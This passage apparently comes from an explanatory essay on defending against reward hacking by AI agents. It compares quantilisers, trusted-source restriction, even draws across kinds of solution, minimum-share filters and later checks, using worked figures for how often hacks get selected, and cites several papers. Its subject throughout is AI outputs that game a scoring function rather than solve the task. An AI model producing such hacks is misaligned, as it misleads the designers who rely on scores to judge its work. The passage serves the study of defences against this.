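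*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that training loses solutions more often than it gains them. On a leg-counting task, the trained model answered 28% of questions correctly on its first attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the original reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

A quantiliser that makes a rare good solution common does the same for rare hacks. Suppose the clean source produces a new method once in 1,000 outputs, and it scores above the other honest methods but below the hacks. At q = 0.2%, the quantiliser uses the new method half the time and a hack 5% of the time.

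Sampling evenly across 20 kinds of solution gives any new method a 5% chance of being drawn, however rarely people use it. The hack has the same chance, so the designers need a later check to tell the two apart.

### The conditions side by side

"Clean source" here means the one whose high-scoring outputs include 0.1% hacks.

| Condition | Which defence does better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted source, five hacks in the top 100 | Even draw | 5% hacks, against 100% with a higher bar |
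| Clean source | Restricting to the source | 0.1% hacks, against 5% |
| Source with 30% hacks | Even draw | 5% hacks, against 30% |
| One hack in 900 versions | Clean source, or else drawing by kind | Extra versions distort only a draw by output |
| A hack costs 100 | Clean source, or else using nothing | The hack fraction must be below 0.9% |
| Five outputs, all used | Clean source | 0.5% chance of at least one hack, against 23% |
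| Five outputs and a later check, but no clean source | Even draw, by kind if hacks have many versions | The check cuts hacks from 5% to 0.6%, against 4.5% with the 30% source |
| The source never produces the good methods | Even draw if hacks are cheap, the source if they are costly | 0.855 against 0.5, or −4.1 against 0.5 |

The clean source does better in most of these comparisons, but designers often don't have one or can't tell whether they do. The even draw's 5% also depends on the assumption that honest kinds outnumber hacks by 19 to 1.

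### Combining the defences

One way to combine the two defences is to restrict the agent to what a trusted source produces, then diversify by kind within that region. Done carelessly, this makes hacking more common than it is in the source. If the region includes everything the source ever produces, the hack is one of 20 kinds, and drawing evenly among them raises its share from 0.1% to 5%, because an even draw does not account for how rarely people use it.

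Excluding kinds of output that fall below a minimum share solves this. Suppose the agent draws evenly from the kinds that make up at least 1% of the source's high-scoring outputs, and the 19 honest kinds are equally common.

| Method | Hacks, clean source | Hacks, 30% source | The same after a later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the source's high scorers | 0.1% | 30% | 0.01%, 4.5% |
| Draw evenly by kind | 5% | 5% | 0.6%, 0.6% |
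| Draw evenly among kinds with at least a 1% share | 0% | 5% | 0%, 0.6% |

The combination does at least as well as either defence alone in both cases. With the clean source, the minimum share excludes the hack. With the bad source, the hack passes the minimum but gets only one share in 20. The combination is therefore useful to designers who don't know which source they have.

It still has two weaknesses. It excludes a new and better method that makes up 0.5% of the source's high-scoring outputs, along with the hack. If the bad source's 30% is made up of ten tricks at 3% each, ten of the 29 eligible kinds are hacks, so the hack fraction becomes 34%, slightly worse than drawing from the source directly.

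*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines the defences during training. A language model earns a diversity reward only for answers above a quality threshold that varies with the prompt, and penalties discourage superficial differences. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.9 would exclude the ordinary outputs and admit every hack. A hack that uses a genuinely different trick could then earn the largest diversity reward, as with the earlier bonuses for correct answers.

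Designers can ask for a varied batch if the solutions will be checked later. *Diversity By Design* (2025) does this for design problems in which a learned score stands in for an expensive test, and reports candidates that are much more varied than those from leading methods and about as good. In the example with 900 versions of one hack, five draws by output are all hacks 61% of the time. Five different kinds always include at least four honest ones, so there is always an honest solution for the check to find. But the batch includes the hack 25% of the time, so designers who use all five without checking are slightly worse off than with five independent draws by kind.

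Designers can also widen a source that lacks good methods. *SAGE* suggests learning from a stronger model, which can supply reasoning that the original never produces, but this also brings in the stronger model's hacks. If 30% of its high-scoring outputs are hacks and the agent takes one output in ten from it, the hack fraction rises from 0.1% to 3.1%. That is below the even draw's 5%, but more than three times what the designers could accept if a hack carries a penalty of 100.
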